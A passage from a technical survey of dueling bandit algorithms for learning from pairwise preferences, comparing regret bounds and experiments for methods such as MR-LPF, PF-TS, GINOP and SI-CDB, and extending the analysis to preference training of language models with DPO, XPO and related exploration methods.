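A bound with an exponent of 1 or more is vacuous, since regret can never exceed half the number of duels. POP-BO's bound is below 1 only if g is less than 1/3, which means that d must be less than ν. MaxMinLCB's bound requires g below 1/2, so d must be less than 2ν. MR-LPF's bound requires g below 1, which always holds. The exponents for ν = 2.5 are:

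| Dimensions | POP-BO | MaxMinLCB | MR-LPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.83 |

At this smoothness, POP-BO has a guarantee in up to two dimensions, MaxMinLCB in up to four, and MR-LPF in any number if its confidence intervals are valid. In three dimensions, the bound on regret after a million duels is about 178,000 for MaxMinLCB and 13,000 for MR-LPF, ignoring constants. MR-LPF's exponent, (ν + d)/(2ν + d), is the same as the one in Scarlett and colleagues' lower bound for total regret.

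POP-BO's figures come from Kayal and colleagues' restatement of its bound, combined with the sharp rate for γ_T. The original theorem by Xu and colleagues is weaker and requires a smoothness above 10.7 in three dimensions. All these exponents come from proven bounds, and the algorithms may do much better in practice.

### High regret early, low regret late

Kayal and colleagues compared MR-LPF with MaxMinLCB on five problems, with simulated Bradley–Terry judges and 60 runs each. Three were random one-dimensional functions that matched the kernel exactly (squared exponential, and Matérn with ν = 2.5 and ν = 1.5), each with 300 duels. The other two were the Ackley function and the Yelp restaurant data from MaxMinLCB's own tests, with 2,000 duels each. They report that MR-LPF eventually achieved lower regret on all five. Its regret per duel was high and nearly constant within each early round,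 then dropped sharply whenever the learner eliminated options.

The round lengths explain this pattern. With 300 duels, the learner eliminates options after duels 18, 92 and 241, so only the last 59 duels benefit from all three tests. With 2,000 duels, the tests come after duels 45, 345 and 1,120. Since the graphs show the regret at each step, the total regret can be large even when the curve ends low.

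Neither algorithm ran with the confidence intervals from its theorem. Both used β = 1 on the synthetic functions. On the Yelp data, Kayal and colleagues tuned β separately for each algorithm, choosing 0.1 for MR-LPF and 2 for MaxMinLCB. They tried no value above 2, so MaxMinLCB might have done better with a larger one.

### Thompson sampling with the dueling kernel

Thompson sampling needs neither rounds nor a search over pairs. *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization with Preferential Feedback* (Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version called *PF-TS*. PF-TS uses the same utility-gap estimate h_t and uncertainty as MaxMinLCB, and treats them as the mean and covariance of a Gaussian process over pairs. The learner draws a random function h̃ from this process, with the spread multiplied by a factor v_t to encourage exploration. It then fixes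 any reference option x₀ and picks the x that maximises h̃(x, x₀).

The choice of reference makes no difference. Every function drawn from this process has the form

h̃(x, x') = f̃(x) − f̃(x'),

where f̃ acts as a random guess at the utility. Changing x₀ only subtracts a different constant from every option's value, so the same option stays on top. To prove this, Lazzaro and colleagues take the difference between h̃(x, x') and h̃(x, x₀) − h̃(x', x₀). Because both the mean and the dueling kernel are built from differences, this quantity has mean zero and variance zero, so it is always zero.

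Upper confidence bounds don't have this property, because the width of an interval depends on both options. In the closely matched example used for MaxMinLCB, C has the highest upper bound against both A and B, but A has the highest against C. A random draw might instead give A, B and C utilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, making B the choice against any reference. Lazzaro and colleagues tested 25 references on the Ackley function after 200 random duels. The Thompson choice was the same for all of them, while the choice based on upper bounds changed.

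PF-TS chooses a pair by making two independent draws and taking the best option under each. FGTS.CDB does the same for linear utilities, but adds a "feel-good" bonus. Unlike the dueling Thompson sampling of González and colleagues, PF-TS chooses both options by the same rule. It also searches over single options instead of pairs. The draw is harder to compute than the search, since an exact draw over a million options would need a covariance matrix with a million rows.

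### What the two draws guarantee

If v_t equals the width factor of the confidence intervals, PF-TS has regret of order γ_T·√T, up to logarithmic factors. The proof has to account for the unknown best option without an optimistic choice that would do so automatically.

Lazzaro and colleagues show that the draw is wide enough to overestimate the best option, relative to a given reference, at least about 5% of the time. So in at least about 5% of rounds, the learner picks an option it has not yet ruled out, meaning one whose shortfall is no larger than its uncertainty relative to the reference. The uncertainty that matters for regret is therefore, on average, at most about 20 times the uncertainty of the pair shown. Over the run, the uncertainties of the pairs shown add up to order √(T·γ_T).

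The proof depends on the freedom to choose the reference, because it analyses one option of the duel using the other as the reference. This works because the two options are drawn independently, so knowing the second does not change the distribution of the first.

This bound has the same order as MaxMinLCB's and is larger than MR-LPF's by a factor of √γ_T. Lazzaro and colleagues say it matches the result for scores, which is true of ordinary Thompson sampling but not of the best score-based algorithms. The bound also still depends on κ, through both the width factor and the sum of uncertainties. But the learner doesn't need to know the horizon, and it uses every answer immediately. In the proof for continuous spaces, the learner chooses from a grid that becomes finer in each round.

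### Total regret in short runs

Lazzaro and colleagues, two of whom also worked on MR-LPF, compared PF-TS with MR-LPF, MaxMinLCB and POP-BO over 30 runs per problem. One problem was the Ackley function on 40 points, with 300 duels. Another used measured hydrogen yields for 63 catalysts made of silver, gold and zinc, with 800 simulated duels. On both, PF-TS had much lower total regret than MR-LPF and POP-BO, and about the same as MaxMinLCB. It also had substantially lower total regret than MR-LPF after 200 duels on two other problems, a random function and tuning a neural network.

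These results are compatible with Kayal and colleagues' graphs. On the Ackley function, MR-LPF's regret per duel was competitive by the end of the run, but its early rounds had raised its total regret. The better exponent has little effect over a few hundred duels, since √γ_T for a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 in one dimension is only about 1.6 after 300 duels, ignoring constants. MR-LPF therefore has the strongest bound for long runs on rough functions, while PF-TS or MaxMinLCB is the better choice for a few hundred duels if the regret of every duel matters.

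As in most of these tests, the settings did not follow the theory. For λ = 0.05 and a 5% error level, the theorem requires a v_t of at least 44 in every round, even with the smallest possible κ. In the experiments, v_t was about 4 after 300 duels.

Lazzaro and colleagues also ran ordinary Thompson sampling with noisy scores. For the same number of queries, it had markedly lower regret than any of the duel-based algorithms, so the constants hidden in the matching rates matter in practice. They then gave both kinds of feedback the same budget on the catalyst data and varied the cost of a score from one to seven times that of a duel. Once scores were expensive enough, PF-TS found better catalysts.

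## GINOP and SI-CDB: general reward models and one-sided comparisons

MR-LPF keeps the curvature constant κ out of most of its regret bound by moving to nearly even duels, but it needs a kernel that suits the utility function. GINOP and SI-CDB, two algorithms from September 2026, work with any class of utility functions that contains the true one, such as a short list of formulas or a family of curves. Both keep κ out of the fastest-growing part of the regret bound.

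### Saturation

Duels between very unequal options reveal little about the size of the gap, an effect known as *saturation*. Gaps of 0 and 0.5 give win probabilities of 0.5 and 0.622, which a learner can easily distinguish with a few hundred duels. Gaps of 6 and 6.5 give 0.9975 and 0.9985, and distinguishing those takes about 118 times as many duels.

The learner needs the size of the reward gap between two options to predict how other options will do. If a customer always prefers a 1 kg suitcase to an 11 kg one, the learner can infer that lighter is better, but not how much a kilogram matters compared with the price.

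In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call a guarantee saturation-sensitive if its leading term grows with the worst-case inverse slope of the sigmoid. The bounds for MaxInP and CoLSTIM are saturation-sensitive by this definition, because κ multiplies √T in both.

### Neural dueling bandits

An earlier method for non-linear utilities has the same weakness. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network h on the past duels with the logistic loss. The NDB-UCB algorithm first picks the option x with the highest predicted utility, then pairs it with the x' that maximises h(x') + ν·σ(x', x), where σ is the uncertainty of the pair and ν sets its weight. A variant, NDB-TS, replaces the bonus ν·σ(x', x) with a random draw for each candidate x'.

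The theory covers only very wide networks. Training barely moves the weights of such a network, so its output is nearly linear in a long list of features, which are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at initialisation. The analysis can then follow the one for linear utilities. The regret is of order κ·D·√T, up to logarithms, where D is an *effective dimension* that resembles the information gain and must grow more slowly than √T. Verma and colleagues prefer neural networks to Gaussian processes because networks can express more complex functions, but the very wide networks covered by their theorem behave much like kernel methods.

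The theorem also assumes that utilities lie between −1 and 1. The gap between two utilities is therefore at most 2 and κ is at most 9.5, so saturation hardly arises.

In tests with five options and five features, both neural algorithms had lower regret than CoLSTIM and two other linear methods. The utilities were 10(θ·x)² and cos(3θ·x), which no linear method can represent. The first utility takes values well outside the range from −1 to 1, and the networks had only 50 units per layer, so the tests show the value of a non-linear model but do not check the theorem.

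### A confidence set for any class

GINOP and SI-CDB use the same kind of log-loss confidence set as POP-BO, but their margin β does not grow like √T. For a finite class, β grows with the logarithm of the number of functions. For an infinite class, the *covering number* N replaces this count. N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class, as in POP-BO's margin. For linear utilities with d features, log N is about d·log T.

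The tighter margin comes from *Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026), which studies learners that show one option at a time. Its proof uses the fact that when a wrong function predicts almost as well as the true one, the wrong function's lead or deficit fluctuates very little. POP-BO's proof, by contrast, allows for the largest possible fluctuation in every duel.

### How GINOP picks a pair

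Ben Yahmed and colleagues' algorithm, *GINOP* (Generic INformative OPtimism), chooses both options in one step. With f̂ as the best fit, it picks the pair that maximises

f̂(x) + f̂(x') + ω(x, x'),

where ω(x, x') is the largest disagreement about the gap between x and x' among the functions in the confidence set. The first two terms favour good options. The third favours pairs whose gap is uncertain.

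Suppose only three functions remain in the confidence set:

| Function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | 1.2 | −1 |
| Third | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The gap between A and B is 0.5, −0.2 or 0.8, so ω is 1.0 and the pair (A, B) scores 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5. The pair (B, C) scores −0.5 + 2.7 = 2.2, (A, A) scores 2.0, and (A, C) scores 1.7. GINOP therefore compares A with B.

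The regret proof takes four steps, assuming that the true utility f is in the confidence set.

1. The true shortfall of x is at most the estimated one plus its possible error: f(x*) − f(x) ≤ f̂(x*) − f̂(x) + ω(x*, x). The same holds for x'.
2. GINOP could have shown x* with x' but preferred x with x'. Hence f̂(x*) − f̂(x) ≤ ω(x, x') − ω(x*, x').
3. It could also have shown x with x*. Hence f̂(x*) − f̂(x') ≤ ω(x, x') − ω(x*, x).
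4. Adding the two shortfalls cancels both widths that involve x*. What remains is 2ω(x, x'), so the utility regret of the round is at most ω(x, x').

MaxInP reaches a similar bound by first removing options that cannot be the best. GINOP doesn't need that step, because its score already includes the estimated utilities of both options.

### SI-CDB and its 2, −1, −2 objective

*SI-CDB* (Saturation-Insensitive Contextual Dueling Bandits) chooses one option at a time and allows for a context that changes from round to round. Its first option, the *target* x, is the one with the highest estimated utility. It then searches over all options x' and all functions g in the confidence set for the pair that maximises

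2·g(x') − 1·f̂(x') − 2·g(x).

The winning x' is the *comparator*. Up to a constant, the objective equals f̂(x') plus twice the amount by which the value of x' relative to the target is higher under g than under f̂. When utilities are linear and the confidence set is an ellipsoid, this is CoLSTIM's rule for choosing the second option, with the uncertainty term doubled.

The coefficients allow a short regret proof. Zhang and colleagues add the shortfalls of both options without halving the sum, so the regret of a round is R = 2f(x*) − f(x) − f(x'). Let g be the function chosen together with the comparator, and assume again that the confidence set contains f.

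1. The learner could have chosen x* with f, so that choice scores no higher than the actual one: 2f(x*) − f̂(x*) − 2f(x) ≤ 2g(x') − f̂(x') − 2g(x).
2. Leaving only 2f(x*) on the left gives 2f(x*) ≤ 2f(x) − 2[g(x) − g(x')] + f̂(x*) − f̂(x').
3. Subtracting f(x) + f(x') from both sides turns the left side into the regret: R ≤ [f(x) − f(x')] − 2[g(x) − g(x')] + [f̂(x*) − f̂(x')].
4. The target has the highest estimated utility, so f̂(x*) ≤ f̂(x). Replacing f̂(x*) with f̂(x) removes the last mention of x*.
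5. Write Δ for the gap that a function assigns to the pair shown, such as Δ_f = f(x) − f(x'). Then R ≤ Δ_f − 2Δ_g + Δ_f̂ = (Δ_f̂ − Δ_f) + 2(Δ_f − Δ_g).

The regret is therefore at most the error of f̂ on the pair shown plus twice the error of g on that pair. Both errors concern a duel whose outcome the learner is about to see, and the bound includes no error at the unknown best option.

In the example with three functions, the target is A. The objective is 0.4 for C with the third function, −0.1 for B with the second, and −1 for A, so SI-CDB compares A with C. If the second function is the true one, B is the best option but is not in the duel. The regret is then 2.4 − 1 + 1 = 2.4. The decomposition allows regret of up to 3.4, because f̂ has the right gap between A and C and the third function is wrong by 1.7.

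This choice is odd because all three functions rate A above C, so C cannot be the best option. A simpler rule avoids it and has the same guarantee. The learner keeps the greedy target but picks x' and g to maximise g(x') − g(x). Since it could have picked x* and f, f(x*) − f(x) ≤ −Δ_g, so R ≤ Δ_f − 2Δ_g. The greedy choice makes Δ_f̂ at least zero, so adding it to the right side gives step 5 again. The rest of Zhang and colleagues' proof uses only this inequality and the fact that f̂ and g are in the confidence set, so their theorem holds for the simpler rule with the same constants.

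In the example, the simpler rule compares A with B. It always picks a comparator that is the best option under at least one remaining function. NDB-UCB and the greedy version of CoLSTIM work this way, which suggests the confidence set and the analysis matter more than the −1 in the objective.

### Why the regret has to count both options

To limit the errors in the decomposition, the proof needs a lower bound on the sigmoid's slope at the duel shown. If R is small, both options are nearly as good as the best one, so the gap between them is at most R. With R = 0.5, the slope is at least 0.235, close to its maximum of 0.25.

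This conclusion does not follow if regret counts only the target. If the target is the best option and the comparator is ten units worse, the target's regret is zero, but the duel is saturated, with a slope of 0.000045. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a learner should keep the regret of both options low even if only the target's performance matters.

Their proof uses a threshold u to divide the rounds into two kinds, which the learner does not need to distinguish. In rounds where both errors are at most u, the regret is at most 3u and all the relevant gaps are at most 4u, so the proof can use the slope at 4u instead of the worst slope. In every other round, some function that fits the past duels well predicts the new one poorly. The proof bounds the number of these rounds by a quantity that contains κ but grows only logarithmically with T.

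Ben Yahmed and colleagues do without a threshold. They use the fact that the slope at the duel shown is at least ¼ minus half the round's utility regret. This gives an inequality for the total regret R_T of the form

R_T ≤ a + b·√R_T,

where a grows like √T and does not contain κ, while b² contains κ but has no factor of √T. Solving it gives R_T ≤ 2a + 2b², so κ never multiplies √T.

### The eluder dimension

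Both proofs also need a limit on how often the confidence set can be wrong about a new duel. The determinant provides this limit for linear utilities, and the information gain provides it for kernels. For general classes, researchers use the *eluder dimension*, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013.

For a small error ε, a new query is *independent* of the earlier ones if two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier queries and still differ by more than ε on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every query is independent of those before it. It measures how many times a learner that has fitted all its data can still be wrong by more than ε on a new query.

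Suppose exactly one of 100 options has utility 1 and the rest have utility 0. Testing an option with utility 0 reveals almost nothing about the others, so the eluder dimension is about 100. Linear functions are much easier to learn, because a few queries determine all the weights. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) shows more generally that the dimension is at most the number of inputs when the input set is finite, and about the number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors, when the functions are linear.

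The dimension can also be exponentially large. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), this happens even for a single ReLU neuron, a function that is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Such a neuron can be zero almost everywhere and positive in one small region, so each query that misses that region rules out very little. The same construction works for duels against a fixed option of utility zero, and because the gaps are small, the slope of the sigmoid does not help. GINOP and SI-CDB accept classes built from such neurons, but their bounds are useless for these classes.

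Saturation causes a further problem. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves that a bound on the eluder dimension of linear functions passed through a curve such as the sigmoid requires the curve's slope to stay away from zero. Bakhtiari and colleagues show that the dimension of such a class must eventually grow exponentially with the range S of the utilities. Their lower bound is weak at ordinary scales, since it stays below the number of features until S is about 290, but it shows that no proof based on the usual eluder dimension can avoid an exponential factor across all values of S.

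Both algorithms therefore rely on a local version, which appears only in the analysis:

- SI-CDB uses the *localised eluder dimension* of Bakhtiari and colleagues. It measures a function's error by how much worse the function predicts the answers than the truth does, and considers only small errors. For linear utilities and small enough errors, it is of order d, up to logarithms.
- GINOP uses a *locally sensitive eluder dimension*. It measures the error on a new duel as the squared error in the gap times the slope at the true gap. An error of 1 therefore counts as 0.25 in an even duel and as 0.000045 when the true gap is 10. This dimension is also of order d for linear utilities, and at most of order γ_T for kernels.

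Ben Yahmed and colleagues object to an earlier form of the localised dimension, which considered only functions close to the true one. They point out that the regret bound then included the number of rounds in which the chosen function was not close, which could grow in proportion to T. Bakhtiari and colleagues have since published a corrected definition and proofs, crediting Marc Abeille, one of GINOP's designers, with finding a serious error. Zhang and colleagues use the corrected definition, which limits the size of the errors instead of the set of functions, so the objection does not apply to SI-CDB.

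### The two regret bounds

Write D for the local dimension that each paper uses. Up to constants and logarithms, GINOP's regret is at most

√(T · log N · D) + κ · log N · D².

SI-CDB's bound holds for every threshold u, so the proof can use whichever value gives the smallest total:

√(T · B · log N · D / s'(4u)) + B² · log N · D / (u² · s'(2B)).

Here B bounds the size of the utilities, so 2B is the largest possible gap between two of them. A small u keeps the slope in the first term near ¼ but makes the second term larger.

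For linear utilities, log N and D are both of order d. GINOP's bound becomes

d√T + κd³,

and its first term matches the known d√T lower bound. For SI-CDB, Zhang and colleagues set u² equal to s'(2B), because their limit on D holds only for small errors, and obtain

d√(BT) + d²B² / s'(2B)².

The slope is squared because s'(2B) appears once directly and once through u². When the largest gap occurs, 1/s'(2B) equals κ, so SI-CDB's remainder contains κ² and GINOP's contains κ. SI-CDB has the smaller main term, however. GINOP's stated bound treats the range S as a constant, but its proof contains a factor of about S where SI-CDB has √B.

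The kernel version of GINOP's bound is γ_T·√T + κγ_T³. Its first term is larger than MR-LPF's √(γ_T·T) by a factor of √γ_T. For a Matérn kernel, the second term grows more slowly than the first only if the smoothness ν is above 1.5 times the number of dimensions. With ν = 2.5, this is true only in one dimension. In three dimensions, the second term grows like T^1.13, which makes the bound worse than the trivial linear one, while MaxMinLCB's bound grows like T^0.88.

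### Are comparisons as informative as scores?

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. They argue that in duels, a good learner eventually compares the best option with itself or with near equals, where the slope of the sigmoid is ¼ whatever the range of utilities. The main term is then d√T, as it is with noisy scores. If a judge instead gives a yes or no about a single option, the slope at the best option depends on its utility and may be tiny.

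This supports the claim about growth rates for very long runs, but the remainder can be much larger than the main term for any realistic run. The table uses ten features and utilities between −5 and 5, so κ is about 22,000. It ignores constants and logarithms, and includes MaxInP's κ·d·√T for comparison.

| Algorithm | Bound | Duels before the bound is below the largest possible regret | Duels before the √T term exceeds the remainder |
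|---|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | κd√T | 490 million | No remainder |
| GINOP | d√T + κd³ | 2.2 million | 5 × 10¹² |
| SI-CDB | d√(BT) + d²B²/s'(2B)² | 60 billion | 3 × 10²¹ |

GINOP's bound becomes useful after about 1/200 as many duels as MaxInP's, although GINOP's main term dominates only after about 5 × 10¹² duels. SI-CDB's bound is worse than MaxInP's until about 3 × 10¹³ duels.

These figures are upper bounds, and actual regret may be far lower. A learner can stop showing an option without knowing whether it is 8 or 10 units worse, so a sharper proof might shrink the remainders greatly. Until such a proof exists, the theorems do not show that comparisons match scores in runs of ordinary length. Lazzaro and colleagues' comparison with noisy scores suggests the opposite.

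### How GINOP performed

Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP in three settings, each with 30 options, 2,000 duels and 20 trials. Zhang and colleagues report no experiments with SI-CDB.

GINOP had lower regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and FGTS.CDB with linear utilities and 10, 15 or 20 features. When the utility was the one-dimensional Ackley function, with a Matérn kernel of smoothness 2.5, GINOP clearly beat POP-BO and MaxMinLCB and performed about as well as MR-LPF. It also had lower regret than NDB-UCB and NDB-TS when the utility was cos(3θ·x) with ten features.

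Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute these results to GINOP's better dependence on κ. This is plausible for the Ackley function, whose values on a grid of 30 points span about 12 units, so many duels are almost completely one-sided. MR-LPF's good result there is consistent with this explanation, since it removes κ in a different way. However, κ was at most 57 in the linear tests and 9.5 in the cosine test, and other differences could explain GINOP's lead in those settings. For example, CoLSTIM's recommended settings include an opening phase of 300 duels with ten features and 600 with twenty. Ben Yahmed and colleagues do not specify which class of functions GINOP searched in the cosine test. If it contained only cosines, GINOP had far less to learn than the neural networks did.

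The tested version of GINOP probably used a smaller margin β than the theorem requires. For the linear tests with ten features, the required β is larger than the greatest possible difference in log loss between two functions after all 2,000 duels. With that margin, the confidence set would never exclude any function, so GINOP could not have estimated how uncertain each gap was.

### The cost of searching a general class

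For linear and kernel utilities, GINOP has a simple formula for ω, so it needs about as much computation as existing methods. The formula is a version of MaxInP's width that weights duels by slope, so that one even duel counts as much as 5,500 duels with a gap of 10.

Other classes have no such formula. To find ω for one pair, the learner has to search the confidence set twice, once for the function with the largest gap and once for the function with the smallest. With 30 options there are 435 pairs of different options, so a round takes 870 searches. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave a more efficient method to future work. SI-CDB fixes the target first, so it needs only one search for each possible comparator, or 30 per round, in addition to fitting f̂. Each search is still hard if the class consists of neural networks, because the log loss of a network has many local minima.

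Zhang and colleagues suggest some shortcuts. The learner can start from the previous round's model and improve it with a fixed number of gradient steps, using a sample of past duels instead of all of them. To find the comparator, it can alternate between improving g with x' fixed and improving x' with g fixed, and discard any g that leaves the confidence set. They have not tested this version, and their regret bound assumes that the learner solves every search exactly.

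## Choosing which answers to compare when training and prompting language models

Training a language model on people's preferences is a contextual dueling bandit problem. The prompt is the context, and a judge compares two replies to it. A *reward model*, a neural network that scores replies, usually serves as the utility. The language model is the policy, which gives every possible reply to a prompt a probability.

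Language models change the standard duelling-bandit problem in four ways. First, a reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^500 forms, so no learner can search them all for the strongest challenger, and it has to draw replies from the model or choose from a short list. Second, labels arrive in large batches, because each update means retraining a network. Third, developers penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. Fourth, a paid annotator loses little by reading a bad reply, so the quality of the final model matters more than the regret accumulated during the comparisons, unless the judges are the product's own users.

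### Turning duels into a policy

Write π(x) for the probability that a model gives reply x to some prompt, and π₀(x) for the starting model's probability. The usual goal is the policy with the highest value of

J(π) = average of f(x) − τ · KL(π, π₀).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and τ sets the weight of this penalty. (Most papers call it β, which stands for the width of confidence bounds in earlier sections.)

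*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and co-authors published in 2023, trains the policy on duels without a separate reward model. Wei, Guo and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, set out the derivation:

1. The policy that maximises J is π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(f(x)/τ) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
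2. Solving for the utility gives f(x) = τ · log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + τ · log Z.
3. In a utility gap between two replies to the same prompt, the term τ · log Z cancels.

Every policy therefore has an *implied utility*, g(x) = τ · log(π(x)/π₀(x)), and DPO fits it to the duels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For example, if replies A, B and C have utilities 1, 0.5 and −1, the starting model gives each a third of the time, and τ = 0.5, then the best policy gives A 72% of the time, B 27% and C 1%. The implied gap between A and B is 0.5 · log(0.72/0.27) ≈ 0.5, which matches the true gap.

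### XPO: a bonus for moving away from the starting model

Online DPO repeatedly samples two replies from the current model, gets a preference label and retrains, so it explores only through the model's own randomness. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can fail even with only two possible replies, if the starting model hardly ever gives the better one. In their example, with constant probability, every policy in the first ½ · exp(1/(8τ)) rounds (about 134,000 for τ = 0.01) falls at least 1/8 short of the best J.

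Their algorithm, *XPO*, draws one reply from the current model and the other, x₀, from the starting model. It then picks the policy that minimises

−Σ log s(g(winner) − g(loser)) + α · Σ log π(x₀).

The first sum is the DPO loss. The second, weighted by α, is the exploration term, which favours policies that make the starting model's replies less likely.

The exploration term is a form of optimism. For a utility f, the highest achievable J is V = τ · log Z, so an optimistic learner would prefer utilities with a high V. But V includes the added constant, which duels cannot reveal. What duels can pin down is V relative to the utility of a particular reply, and by step 2 above,

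V − f(x₀) = −τ · log(π(x₀)/π₀(x₀)).

Since π₀ is fixed, making this difference larger means making log π(x₀) smaller. POP-BO also maximises an optimistic advantage over a reference option.

Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that a bonus for V alone, the basis of two similar methods, does not affect the policy under this penalty. XPO's actual term does meet their condition for optimism, because it most strongly discourages replies that the starting model gives often.

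Suppose the starting model gives an unusual reply G once in 1,000 draws, and all duels so far were between ordinary replies. A policy that gives G half the time and halves the probability of everything else fits those duels just as well as the starting model does. The two policies therefore have the same DPO loss, but the new one has a lower XPO loss because log π(x₀) falls by log 2 for every ordinary x₀. With τ = 0.1, the implied utility of G under the new policy is about 0.7 above the rest, which predicts that G will win two duels in three. G now appears in about half of the new duels, and if it wins less often than predicted, the DPO loss rises and training lowers G's probability again.

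### XPO's guarantee and the coverage condition

Let π* be the policy with the highest J, x a reply from the current policy π, and x₀ a reply from the starting model. On average over these draws,

J(π*) − J(π) = τ · [log π(x₀) − log π*(x₀)] + [g(x) − g(x₀)] − [f(x) − f(x₀)].

The last two brackets together equal the error in the implied utility gap for the duel XPO is about to run. The unknown π* appears only in the first bracket. XPO controls that bracket because it could have chosen π*, which has no error on any duel. As with GINOP, a policy can be much worse than the best only if it is wrong about a duel whose result the algorithm is about to observe.

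The proof also has to limit how often such surprises can occur. For GINOP this limit is the eluder dimension, and for XPO it is the *coverability coefficient* C. Each distribution μ over replies has a largest ratio π(x)/μ(x) across all replies x and all policies π in the class, and C is the smallest that this largest ratio can be for any choice of μ. If the ordinary replies in the example count as one reply, a μ that gives G half the time has a ratio of at most 2. With the starting model as μ, the ratio could reach 1,000, and earlier guarantees depended on that larger number. For a class of unrelated policies, C can be as large as the number of possible replies, which would make the bound useless.

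With high probability, the best policy from T rounds of XPO has a shortfall in J of at most order

(V_max + R) · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|·T) / T),

up to further logarithms. R is the range of the utilities, V_max bounds the implied utilities, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class, which must include π*. There is no factor of exp(1/τ), so XPO avoids the failure of online DPO. The factor e^(2R) is severe, however: for a range of 10 it is about 485 million.

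### Avoiding exponential dependence on the reward range

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor to the opponent. If the starting model's replies are 10 units worse than the best reply, the best reply beats them 99.995% of the time and a reply 1 unit below the best beats them 99.988% of the time, so these comparisons barely distinguish the two. Against an opponent as good as the weaker of the two, the win rates would be 73% and 50%. Chen and colleagues therefore improve the opponent in stages.

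Within a stage, a routine called *POPO* keeps the opponent x' fixed. Its bonus rewards a high predicted chance of beating that opponent instead of a high utility. It aims for low *preference-based regret*, the sum over rounds of

P(x* beats x') − P(x beats x').

This regret grows only like √T, with no exponential factor, because POPO doesn't need to convert probabilities into utilities. The policy POPO has found becomes the next opponent at the end of the stage.

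If the opponent is far below the best reply, the best reply beats it almost every time. Low preference-based regret means that the new policy also beats it almost every time, so the new policy must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount. After about R stages, the opponent is close to the best. From then on, if x is at most 1 unit better than the opponent, its utility shortfall is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability.

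The full algorithm, *SE-POPO*, needs on the order of d·R⁷/ε² labels to find a policy within ε of the best when win probabilities are linear in d features. For R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, while XPO's bound squares e^(2R), giving a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷. POPO avoids the exponential factor by replacing the usual regret with a preference-based one, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe this work, but SE-POPO's final guarantee is for ordinary utility. That guarantee covers only the policy at the end of the run and does not bound the total regret of duels against weak early opponents.

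### Does the exploration bonus help?

Xie and colleagues compared XPO with DPO on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, in three rounds of large batches labelled by a preference model. Two later papers repeated the comparison with their own methods added. Li and colleagues' method, *GEB*, replaces XPO's logarithm with other decreasing functions of the policy's probabilities. The table shows percentages after three rounds, with the best of three GEB variants:

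| Paper and test | DPO | XPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3 | 29.4 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 (SE-POPO) |
| Chen and colleagues, win rate on held-out prompts | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.3 (SE-POPO) |
| Li and colleagues, win rate, Mistral model | 78.4 | 79.7 | 81.0 (GEB) |
| Li and colleagues, win rate, Llama 3 model | 73.1 | 72.4 | 75.0 (GEB) |

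The gains are small. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with another random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's lead in any row. Chen and colleagues also found that XPO and SE-POPO produce slightly longer replies than DPO, which they attribute to the exploration term.

A theoretical result helps explain why plain DPO is hard to beat. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that fits the data, adopts the best policy for that fit, and compares its replies with the starting model's. The learner uses no bonus or confidence bounds, yet its regret, measured in J, grows only like log T. It needs no added exploration because of the penalty. With utilities between 0 and 1, the best policy for any utility function gives each reply between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ) times its starting probability, so the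 starting model always has some chance of producing a good reply.

Their bound for general preferences includes a factor of e^(1/τ), which is 2.7 for τ = 1, about 22,000 for τ = 0.1 and more than 10⁴³ for τ = 0.01. The bound is therefore compatible with Xie and colleagues' example, where online DPO fails for small τ.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) evaluates the same kind of learner only by the reply that its reward model ranks highest. The total regret of that reply stays bounded no matter how long the learner runs, because the learner can identify the best reply long before it has the right probabilities for all the others. With a fixed set of duels between the starting model's replies, the number of labels needed for an error of ε grows only as log(1/ε). Both results require the best reply to lead by a fixed margin under every utility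 function in the class, which rules out near-ties. Neither result bounds the regret of the replies shown to judges.

A bonus should therefore matter most when good replies are rare under the starting model. Li and colleagues tested this with about 12,000 maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in two attempts. They gave the trained models 16 attempts at each problem in three benchmarks. The model trained with DPO solved 56.9% on average, and the one trained with the best GEB variant solved 62.8%. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the scores were 23.2% and 29.5%. These gains are clearly larger than those in the table.

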